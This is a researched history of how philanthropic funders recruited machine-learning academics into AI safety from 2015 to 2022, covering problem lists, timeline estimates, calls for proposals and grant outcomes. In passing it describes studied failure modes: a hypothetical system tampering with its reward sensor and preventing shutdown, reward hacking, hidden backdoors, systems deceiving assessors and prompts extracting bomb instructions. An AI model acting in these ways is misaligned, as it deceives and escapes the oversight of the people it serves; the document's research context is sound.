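# Drawing mainstream machine-learning academics into AI safety before 2022

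## What funders wanted from machine-learning academics, and when they expected to need it

Between 2015 and 2021, a few philanthropic funders and researchers tried to get university machine-learning groups to work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. They published lists of open problems, invited research proposals, gave grants to professors they chose and paid for doctoral students. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran the first open call for proposals, mostly with money from Elon Musk.

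### Models and how they fail

Machine learning (ML) means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one that labels photographs, a programmer runs it on pictures people have already labelled, measures how far its answers are from theirs, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model labels new pictures fairly well. Most of the models in this history are neural networks, which have so many parameters that nobody can tell from reading them why a particular picture gets a particular label. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts text.

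In reinforcement learning, a system has no labelled answers to copy. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made Open Philanthropy's case for entering the field, used the example of a DeepMind program that plays many Atari games very well by choosing controller inputs that raise the score. Karnofsky then imagined a far more capable system acting outside a video game. It could maximise its reward by altering the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from switching the system off or reversing the change. This would formally solve the problem its designers set, but not in a way they would want. The solution might not appear during testing, since only a sophisticated system with a lot of real-world data could find it.

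Alignment aims to prevent this sort of outcome by getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working on unusual, shifted or hostile inputs. Monitoring means detecting misuse, errors or hidden behaviour, for example by flagging an input unlike anything in the training data or by checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes robustness as withstanding hazards, monitoring as identifying them, and alignment as steering the system.

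The standard illustration of poor robustness is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as Open Philanthropy's program officer for the subject, Daniel Dewey (2017) showed a doctored picture of a panda. The network's designers had wanted it to classify images as people do, but it was easy to construct a picture on which it did something no person would. Dewey added that this fragility did not fully represent misalignment. Researchers could study adversarial examples on the models they already had, whereas Karnofsky's reward-tampering system did not exist. Karnofsky wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI of 2016.

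### Why universities

By early 2015, some academics were saying publicly that safety deserved research. Professors at Berkeley, Toronto, Montreal and Carnegie Mellon were among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories observed that AI research had focused largely on techniques that are neutral as to purpose, and they recommended more work on making capable systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, but signing did not commit them to a research project.

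A year later, Karnofsky still saw few people with substantial experience of mainstream ML research at the handful of organisations working on risks from advanced AI. Most of these organisations were connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Karnofsky wanted leading ML researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, but judged that their field, "culturally and institutionally", gave them little incentive to do so.

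Besides their technical skill, he wanted ML researchers involved because he thought they were best placed to judge which problems were tractable and whose work was good. He also feared that if a funder promoted lines of research that leading figures had not helped to shape, other researchers might take all risk-focused work less seriously. Dewey argued that the academic field already contained the people with the right skills, so a funder could influence it directly. He contrasted this with AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, where Open Philanthropy did not know which discipline to recruit from.

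By the time Karnofsky wrote, he and his colleagues had requested 35 conversations with AI and ML researchers outside their circle and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and those with views seemed broadly supportive. The sample probably overstated support for the plan, because a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being sceptical declined to talk, and people tend to be less blunt with a possible funder.

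### How an academic group works

A university ML group is small. Its professor chooses the general direction and raises the money, while PhD students, who typically stay about five years in the United States, do most of the experiments and much of the writing. Their output is conference papers. Dewey told his audience that conferences dominate over journals in machine learning, which surprises people from other sciences. The main general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each take place once a year. An accepted paper counts towards a student's first job, a professor's tenure and the next grant application. A student therefore needs several results in five years that are complete enough for reviewers to judge.

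According to Dewey, an academic grant often covers part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (May 2017) describes an award of this kind, for one professor and three graduate students. A fellowship instead goes to the student, who then depends less on what the professor has money for. Dewey hoped to start one in autumn 2017 and expected much of the good research to come from students who had begun thinking about the problems early.

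Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that many projects from the 2015 call had an average budget of around $60,000 a year. This surprised the reviewers, who would have expected a single graduate student to cost more. A grant too small to cover a student can support a group's existing project, but it will not usually add a person to the group.

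Dewey called starting a new subject inside this system a puzzle of chickens and eggs. Students need a professor who will supervise the topic, professors need students who want to work on it, and both need workshops and venues where other people care about the results. A funder can pay for any of these, but each is of little use until the others exist.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to get

Open Philanthropy gave the same three aims for a series of planned grants to leading AI researchers: to build a pipeline for younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and further establish AI safety as a research field.

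The funder was least sure about technical progress, the aim an outsider would expect. Karnofsky had long given weight to the objection that AI methods would change so much before dangerous systems arrived that any technical work done at the time would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he had come to think that such systems might arrive within 20 years, in which case the methods might not change so much. He had also learned of enough open problems to believe that some work was worth doing whatever the date. A solution found early might apply directly, serve as a stepping stone to a later one, or clarify what properties a safe system should have. It was also hard to gather a community of researchers without concrete problems to give them.

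The other two aims were partly insurance in case the first failed. Karnofsky wrote that helping a field grow could still be valuable even if the specific research proved useless, though he thought the best way to do so was to support people doing good and plausibly useful work. Dewey reasoned similarly about how difficult alignment would be. Some researchers had told him that the problems would be solved as part of the ordinary work of making AI useful, others that work should have started already, and most held views somewhere in between. If the optimists were right, little would be lost by having built the field.

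It is hard to tell which grants improve the long-term future, so Dewey proposed to measure the growth of the field instead. He admitted that growth might not be the correct strategy, but it could at least be counted. When Coefficient Giving's reviewers looked back in 2017 at the 2015 grant, they also found it hard to tell how well it had worked, because its main purpose had been to develop the field.

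In 2016, Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants and said the staff were committing more senior staff time than money. He thought it could be a long while before Open Philanthropy was recommending large amounts of funding. For later use, he listed tools including academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops, fellowships and support for individual researchers.

### When they thought it would matter

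In August 2015, GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, had a loose public timeline for AI. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls it plausible that AI would match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century".

The first numerical estimate came on 6 May 2016, in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. AI could qualify, for example, by performing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost. He put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or higher, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or higher.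 He gave no central date, and in his companion essay he said transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than a century away.

Karnofsky based the estimate mainly on long conversations about recent progress and remaining obstacles with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were friends of his and fairly junior, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. He gave less weight to surveys because he thought respondents answered them without much thought.

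Berger and Oehlsen, two of the organisation's leaders, later recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the figure "felt very bold at the time". It was bold compared with some public statements, such as the ML researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But committing a large funder's staff to the figure was bolder than the figure itself, since the survey that Karnofsky considered the most useful, published by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, had produced similar or earlier dates. Respondents were asked when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs, and their median answer was 2024 and their mean was 2034.

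Karnofsky called a twenty-year timeline "urgent" from a philanthropist's point of view, because in many past cases philanthropy had taken very long to produce results, especially when it supported the gradual growth of a field. He thought that supporting fields and institutions was "necessarily slow", and that it was also what philanthropy did best. For example, a student who began a PhD in autumn 2017 would finish in about 2022. If that student became a professor straight away and took on students in 2023, those students would finish in about 2028, and their own students in the mid-2030s. A funder who took 2036 as an early date for transformative AI could therefore hope for three academic generations before then, each with more supervisors than the last. Reputation builds at a similar pace, as workshop topics become ordinary conference topics and former students become reviewers.

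Funders also had reason to put money into people because no one knew what form advanced AI would take. A technique made for one type of model may be worthless for the next, but a researcher who has learned to think about how models fail can move to the new type. Berger and Oehlsen said the early money went to academic research, new institutions and talent pipelines because it was uncertain which interventions would help.

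The strategy was also meant to help if timelines were short. Dewey said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy could probably make the most difference if transformative AI came early, and that a major test for any grant was whether it would be useful if human-level AI arrived within 20 years or so, which is what he meant by "short timelines". He counted recruiting PhD students among the best ways to prepare for that case too, since they already had many of the necessary skills and could start at once. Even in the 2021 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy staff members Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, writing for themselves, described it as plausible that AI would do the vast majority of productive labour "later this century". By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive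 in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2022

- **11 January 2015:** CSER announces the open letter on robust and beneficial AI.
- **15 January 2015:** CSER (2015) reports that Musk has given $10 million for a research grants programme.
- **22 January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute releases its call for proposals, by the dates in Kumar (2016), in *Grants Timeline*.
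- **1 July 2015:** The institute announces the awards.
- **August 2015:** Open Philanthropy adds $1,186,000, the sum in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.
- **6 May 2016:** Karnofsky publishes the estimate of at least 10% by 2036.
- **June 2016:** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a problem list for ML researchers, appears.
- **May 2017:** Open Philanthropy awards the Stanford grant for Liang and three students.
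- **31 August 2018:** The multi-year grants from the 2015 call end, on Kumar's schedule.
- **September 2021:** Hendrycks and colleagues publish a new problem list.
- **28 October 2021:** Open Philanthropy invites alignment proposals, in posts that abergal (2021) collected as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*.
- **10 January 2022:** Proposals are due.
- **April 2022:** Open Philanthropy makes the awards, which total $16,604,737 in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.

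## Problem lists written for machine-learning researchers

Most of the worries that brought funders into AI safety were about machines that did not exist yet, so PhD students could not run experiments on them. Several groups of researchers wrote problem lists, or research agendas, to turn these worries into work that students could do.

A problem list restates worries about AI as research tasks. Each task needs a model to train, a dataset or simulated environment to test it in, and a score that shows whether one method does better than another. For example, some people fear that a powerful system would cause great damage while pursuing a harmless goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested studying this with a program that has to move a block past many vases. The program earns reward only for moving the block and is not told to spare the vases.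 The layout of the vases changes at every attempt, so the program cannot memorise a safe route. An experimenter can count the broken vases, other groups can repeat the test, and a student whose program breaks fewer has a result to submit to a conference. Whether that result matters for a powerful system depends on how closely breaking vases resembles the damage people fear.

### Broad priorities in 2015

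Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the article on which the Future of Life Institute based its open letter. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tegmark is an MIT physicist and the institute's president. Dewey was then at Oxford and later joined Open Philanthropy. They wrote for all kinds of AI researchers, as well as economists, lawyers and philosophers. Their short-term priorities include forecasting which jobs automation will take, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and defining autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons.

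For computer scientists, they named the areas of verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property, in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Validity concerns how a system with such a proof can still behave badly, because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt for ever. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control means letting its operators correct it once it is running.

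Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then went through the same four areas for far more capable systems. In the area of control, for instance, they discussed a system that resists being switched off because it could not then finish its task. They justified this long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. They thought few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, and recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance comparison supports some spending on this work but does not settle how much or on which problems.

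More than 8,000 people signed the letter. The article would have been less useful to an ML student looking for a project, because it listed topics and earlier work but gave no datasets or scores to go with them. Much of its long-term half also dealt with formal logic and decision theory, which most ML groups did not work on.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out the following year, written mostly by ML researchers at leading laboratories. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Four of them also had ties to the funders. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were the three advisers on Karnofsky's timeline estimate, and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants programme supported Christiano.

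Amodei and colleagues wrote for other ML researchers and left superintelligence out of the argument because they thought extreme scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussions. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They expected accidents to become a bigger problem as more systems used reinforcement learning, worked in complicated environments and acted autonomously. A speech recogniser can usually do only limited harm, whereas a program that runs an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. They added that even small accidents could make the public lose trust in AI.

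They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and proposed experiments for each.

| Problem | How the robot goes wrong | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The test with the block and the vases, described above |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision | Put a program in a simulated world where it can distort what it perceives, and test whether it still pursues the real goal |
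| Scalable oversight | It throws out a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because nobody can check every object | Learn a simple control task while seeing the reward on only 10% of attempts |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy environments whose catastrophes a clever program could predict and avoid |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It cleans an office with harsh materials that worked well in a factory | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, then test whether its confidence is still accurate on noisy or accented speech |

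Amodei and colleagues argued that mistakes like the one that leads a robot to disable its own vision have general causes that can be researched, and are not just a designer's carelessness. A robot can only judge an office through its sensors, so the designer has to reward it for what it sees, which can differ from what is there. A designer may also notice that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. If the causes are general, a remedy found for one robot might carry over to others.

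They also showed that the obvious remedies fail, which suggests that a problem is worth a student's time. To prevent side effects, one might penalise the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would try to stop every change, including changes that other people make. One could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. That works badly if the robot is carrying a heavy box, since stopping suddenly could do harm. Another idea is to penalise the robot's potential influence, measured as the number of bits of information its actions can transmit to its surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of influence, because it can either press the button or not.

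### Starting from extinction

In 2020, Andrew Critch at Berkeley and David Krueger at the Université de Montréal published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which began with the scenarios that Amodei and colleagues had left out. They found no direct discussion of human extinction in the lists of 2015 and 2016, and suggested some reasons. Most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so researchers tend to use those to explain it concretely. News reports that lean on science fiction had also put some academics off the subject. Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing extinction and wanted to know what technical work might help, and did not try to convince sceptics.

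"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, centers on prepotent AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was deployed. Such technology would not need to exceed people in general intelligence, just as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it. Critch and Krueger considered prepotent AI dangerous by default because people can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air, water and food that do not apply to machines.

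"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) sorts 29 research directions by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. It describes most alignment research as concerning one person instructing one system. It warns that if that problem were solved, companies would copy the solution many times, and the copies would interact with each other and with many people. Progress on the simple case could therefore do harm if it led to mass deployment before anyone understood the interactions. In one of the paper's examples, self-driving cars that each serve their own passenger well may still produce traffic jams together.

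For each direction, Critch and Krueger described how it might reduce the risk of extinction, some existing work to build on, and possible harmful side effects. One direction is calibration, which means that about 90% of the statements to which a model gives a 90% probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities. They compared a badly calibrated model to an adviser who has sold many investments as more than 95% likely to double, when only 65% of them did. Amodei and colleagues had wanted calibration from a speech recogniser, while Critch and Krueger hoped that developers could one day get a trustworthy probability that a powerful system was safe before they deployed it. The existing work they cited was ordinary ML research on uncertainty in neural networks, so a student could do the same experiments with either goal in mind. However, they warned that the methods might fail on a system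 that could plan how to deceive its assessors.

### Four areas in 2021

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues returned to the 2016 approach of listing research problems. Two of them, Schulman and Steinhardt, had worked on the earlier list. Hendrycks, the lead author, held an Open Philanthropy fellowship at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini worked at Google. The group expected most of its readers to be technical ML researchers.

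"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" used examples from other fields to argue for starting safety work early. It cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The internet was designed without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for it. The paper also argued that safety ideas need to be tested over time, because experts can miss flaws at first. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and stood for years before someone found the flaw. The paper didn't trust competition to produce safe systems either, since Boeing had cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with its rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people.

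Their four areas are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety:

- **Robustness.** A self-driving car has to ignore a stop sign on somebody's shirt, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Researchers could simulate rare events of this kind and find out where models break.
- **Monitoring.** An attacker can train a face-recognition lock to admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery, and the lock will otherwise work normally. Researchers could divide into attackers who hide such backdoors in models and auditors who try to find them.
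- **Alignment.** In a boat-racing game, a program got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. When developers use a neural network to supply the reward, researchers could search it for similar loopholes before another system exploits them.
- **Systemic safety.** Even a reliable model is unsafe if it runs on software that anyone can break into. Researchers could train models to find the weak points in ordinary software and repair them.

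Hendrycks and colleagues also advised researchers on which problems to choose, which Critch and Krueger had declined to do. They divided the four areas into 12 problems and rated each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection got the highest marks for importance and tractability. They rated robustness to adversarial examples the least neglected because it was one of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences.

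### One translation in numbers

Anomaly detection began as a much vaguer goal, that a model should detect when its training had not prepared it for a situation. Amodei and colleagues introduced this problem, which they called distributional shift, with the example of people flying an aeroplane or looking after children for the first time. They wrote that recognising one's own ignorance helps in such situations, but that few people do it well. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence in the wrong answers.

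The following example, with invented figures, shows how a student could turn that into a number. Suppose a network has been trained to recognise ten kinds of animal. For each picture it produces ten probabilities that add up to 100%, and the highest is its confidence. The student shows it five new pictures of those animals (the familiar inputs) and four pictures of vehicles (the unfamiliar ones). A simple detector subtracts the network's confidence from 100 to get an anomaly score. A high score is a sign that the picture is unfamiliar.

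| Pictures | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| Animals (familiar) | 1, 3, 5, 10, 40 |
| Vehicles (unfamiliar) | 55, 30, 20, 2 |

Pairing each vehicle with each animal makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The detector gets a pair right when it gives the vehicle the higher score. The vehicle that scored 55 beats all five animals, those that scored 30 and 20 beat four animals each, and the one that scored 2 beats only one. The detector is therefore right in 5 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 14 of the 20 pairs, or 70%. Researchers call this figure the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector that guesses gets about 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

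Now suppose the student invents a better detector, which raises the last vehicle's score from 2 to 15 without changing the others. That vehicle now scores higher than four animals, and the result rises to 17 of 20 pairs, or 85%. With thousands of public pictures instead of nine, such an improvement can be the main result of a paper.

An operator who relies on the detector needs to know more than this, because someone has to decide how high a score should set off the alarm, and unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the alarm goes off for 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs, the detector will raise 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so more than 98% of its alarms will be false. Yet if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues warned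 about this problem, known in hospitals as alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding after too many false alarms.

The student also chose the vehicles, whereas the original worry was about situations that nobody had thought of. A detector that does well on vehicles may do badly on something else. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous if they had not seen it before.

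Models also don't always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. A speech recogniser may transcribe a new accent perfectly and then make a mistake with a familiar one. Amodei and colleagues discussed a task closer to their aim, estimating a model's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers. The AUROC also counts every pair equally, although some unfamiliar inputs are a nuisance and others are dangerous. It doesn't help decide what the system should do after the alarm, when there may be no time to ask a person. And the vehicles, unlike a malicious user or a deceptive system, are not trying to get past the detector.

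The task still has some value despite these gaps, because there is little reason to trust a detector with anything harder if it cannot tell vehicles from animals. But researchers can raise the AUROC for years without getting much closer to a system that reliably flags inputs it cannot handle, and a funder who counts papers on anomaly detection would not see how limited the progress was.

### Language models on the lists

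The lists also differ in how well they anticipated large language models. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mentioned machine translation and question answering among AI's recent successes but did not discuss language models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a language model that produces offensive text while confidently treating it as unproblematic. But most of their experiments used simulated robots, video games or speech recognisers, and they worried most about systems that act on the physical world.

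Scalable oversight, one of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", fitted language models better than the paper's examples suggest. The problem is how a system can learn from a small number of expensive human judgments, and the paper lists training a second model to predict the reward as one approach. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later applied to language models, works this way, training a model with a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs.

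Critch and Krueger dated their paper 11 June 2020, weeks after OpenAI had described its language model GPT-3. They were wary of assuming that dangerous AI would take any particular form, but some of what they wrote about language applies well to chatbots. They welcomed research on systems that explain their decisions in ordinary sentences, but warned against training systems to make these explanations convincing, because that would teach a system to deceive people whenever it had made a mistake. They also listed the ability to socially manipulate whole nations as one route to prepotence.

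Language models had a large place in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety," which Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2021. The paper noted that GPT-3 had become able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. It also noted that language models invented fluent explanations for their answers, repeated more misconceptions as they grew, and sometimes gave worse answers than they were capable of. It proposed tests that catch a model contradicting itself, tools that detect made-up information, and a regularly updated set of tests for dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also foresaw, 14 months before ChatGPT came out, that users might get bomb-building instructions from a model with a carefully worded prompt.

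A student who did a five-year PhD on a topic from the 2016 list would have finished at about the time the new list appeared. Some of the student's skills would have carried over to language models, but the toy environments mostly would not have. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still cites two of the older lists, *Concrete Problems* and ARCHES.

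### An objection from real accidents

All four lists are largely about what a developer can change in a system. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute at New York University, objected in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that real accidents mostly have other causes. Their workshop paper is dated 2024 but seems to be older, since its latest references are from 2020. They took three of the five problems from 2016, found a real case that seemed to fit each, and asked what had gone wrong.

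For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes, because companies were developing their software by testing it on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but had come to rely on it too much and did not react. Both cars had a safety mechanism that worked technically, but people did not use it.

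As examples of side effects, Raji and Dobbe gave harms that companies cause knowingly or could have foreseen. Netflix released customer data for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. Poorly paid workers label disturbing pictures used to train models. In cases like these, the system may work just as its designers intended while other people are harmed.

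Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. This example is weaker than the others. They wrote that the project closed because Watson could not adapt to new evidence, and they illustrated this with a cancer drug from 2018, but the article they cited for the hospital's break with Watson appeared in 2017.

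Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers should study engineering practice as well as theory, draw their problems from real cases, and let the people a system affects help decide what counts as safe. Dobbe returned to this theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

One reply is that Amodei and colleagues never claimed to cover everything. They named privacy, fairness, abuse and policy as urgent related subjects and left them to others. An ML student can work on a perception system's confidence but can do very little about the safety culture at Uber. Another reply is that cars from 2016 and 2018 show little about systems capable enough to look for loopholes in their own objectives. That reply is harder for Amodei and colleagues to use, because they had chosen to argue from practical accidents instead of extreme scenarios.

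The crashes support both sides. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Tesla's could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. These look like failures under distributional shift, one of the two problems from 2016 that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. A car that could detect unfamiliar conditions might have slowed down or warned the driver earlier. But a warning would have helped only if the driver was ready to act on it, and neither driver was.

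Later lists incorporated part of the criticism. Critch and Krueger included conflicts among a system's many stakeholders and risk-taking by developers who are racing each other. Hendrycks and colleagues added systemic safety and wrote that policy and governance would be integral to safe deployment. But the directions they proposed for systemic safety were further uses of machine learning, because that was what their readers knew how to do.

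## Open calls for proposals in 2015 and 2021

The problem lists suggested topics for academics to work on but came with no funding. A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's open call for research projects on stated subjects. Unlike a grant to a chosen professor, it can reach researchers the funder has never heard of. It also gives researchers a reason to describe their existing work in the funder's terms. The Future of Life Institute issued the first such call in AI safety in January 2015. Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the 2015 call, issued its own in October 2021.

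### The terms in 2015

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's $10 million. Under its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), a small team could request roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, and a research centre on AI policy could request up to $1.5 million. The institute took its topics from the article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, also invited education and outreach projects, and expected about half the money to go to computer science. Any project that made AI more robust or beneficial could qualify, even on an unlisted topic, but the institute gave priority to work that would still matter for far more capable AI.

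Almost anyone in any country could apply, with or without academic credentials, as long as a non-profit institution administered the money. Applicants did not need to have published on safety, because the institute wanted researchers to enter areas new to them. It also tried not to duplicate ordinary science funding. It wrote that a proposal that suited the institute would generally not suit the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, or DARPA, the US military's research agency.

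Applicants to the Future of Life Institute had less than six weeks to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV. About 300 applied (Tegmark, *AI grant results*, 2015), and the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel then ranked them. On 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams, about one in eight applicants. The grants totalled about $7 million, which came from Musk and Open Philanthropy (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). Applicants had asked for $105 million in total (Future of Life Institute, *2015 Annual Report*, 2016), about 15 times what the institute awarded.

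Open Philanthropy's adviser Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals that, in the staff's impression, would otherwise have dropped out. Ten of them reached the second round and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff also dealt with a condition on Musk's gift, which required the institute to pay out $2 million in each of three years. Funding any one- or two-year project from the gift would have left some of the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 could pay for shorter projects, and many applicants agreed to spread their budgets over a longer period.

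### What the money bought

The 37 awards consisted of 32 grants for research projects, four for conferences and education, and one of $1.5 million for a policy research centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford. The centre received more than a fifth of the money. The Future of Life Institute's annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, while its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The individual awards the institute recommended in 2015 add up to about $6.7 million.

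The research projects had little in common beyond the theme of the call, as some of the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* show:

- **Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State University ($200,000):** systems that notice when they face something their designers did not anticipate, act cautiously and ask people for help.
- **Owain Evans, Oxford ($227,212):** working out what people want from what they choose, given that people plan badly and procrastinate.
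- **Alex Aiken, Stanford ($100,813):** software that comes with a formal proof that it calculates probabilities correctly.
- **Vincent Conitzer, Duke ($200,000):** a system that makes moral judgments by weighing promises, rights and motives as well as consequences.
- **Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs ($100,000):** diagrams of the steps by which people might build superintelligence, with estimates of how likely each step is.

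Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety. Its staff thought it was too early to be confident about which directions would matter once AI became dangerous, and they wanted people from different backgrounds to try different approaches.

They were less pleased that the winning projects included rather little deep learning, the branch of ML that uses large neural networks and was then advancing fastest. Only one of the 32 project titles mentions a deep network. Fuxin Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology received $121,642 for that project, which was about predicting when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy suspected that the application process was partly responsible. On the advice of its first-round reviewers, the institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Some applicants doubted that so small a grant was worth writing a long proposal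 for, and some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the two rounds. The staff did not get to ask those applicants why they had withdrawn, so the link between the withdrawals and the shortage of deep learning is a guess.

The advice about budgets seems to have affected the awards. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the approximate minimum the institute had announced. The average was just under $150,000, and the largest, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

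Universities could keep at most 15% of a grant for overhead, the cost of buildings and administration. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this limit with their university, and others were unsure which kinds of research qualified. Open Philanthropy concluded that a funder should have people from the relevant academic field read its application materials before sending them out.

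### The review of April 2017

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published its assessment in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. Dewey, who had helped the institute run the call, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the call. Together these were about a third of the 37 grants. Dewey had not evaluated the projects in depth and had fairly low confidence in these judgments.

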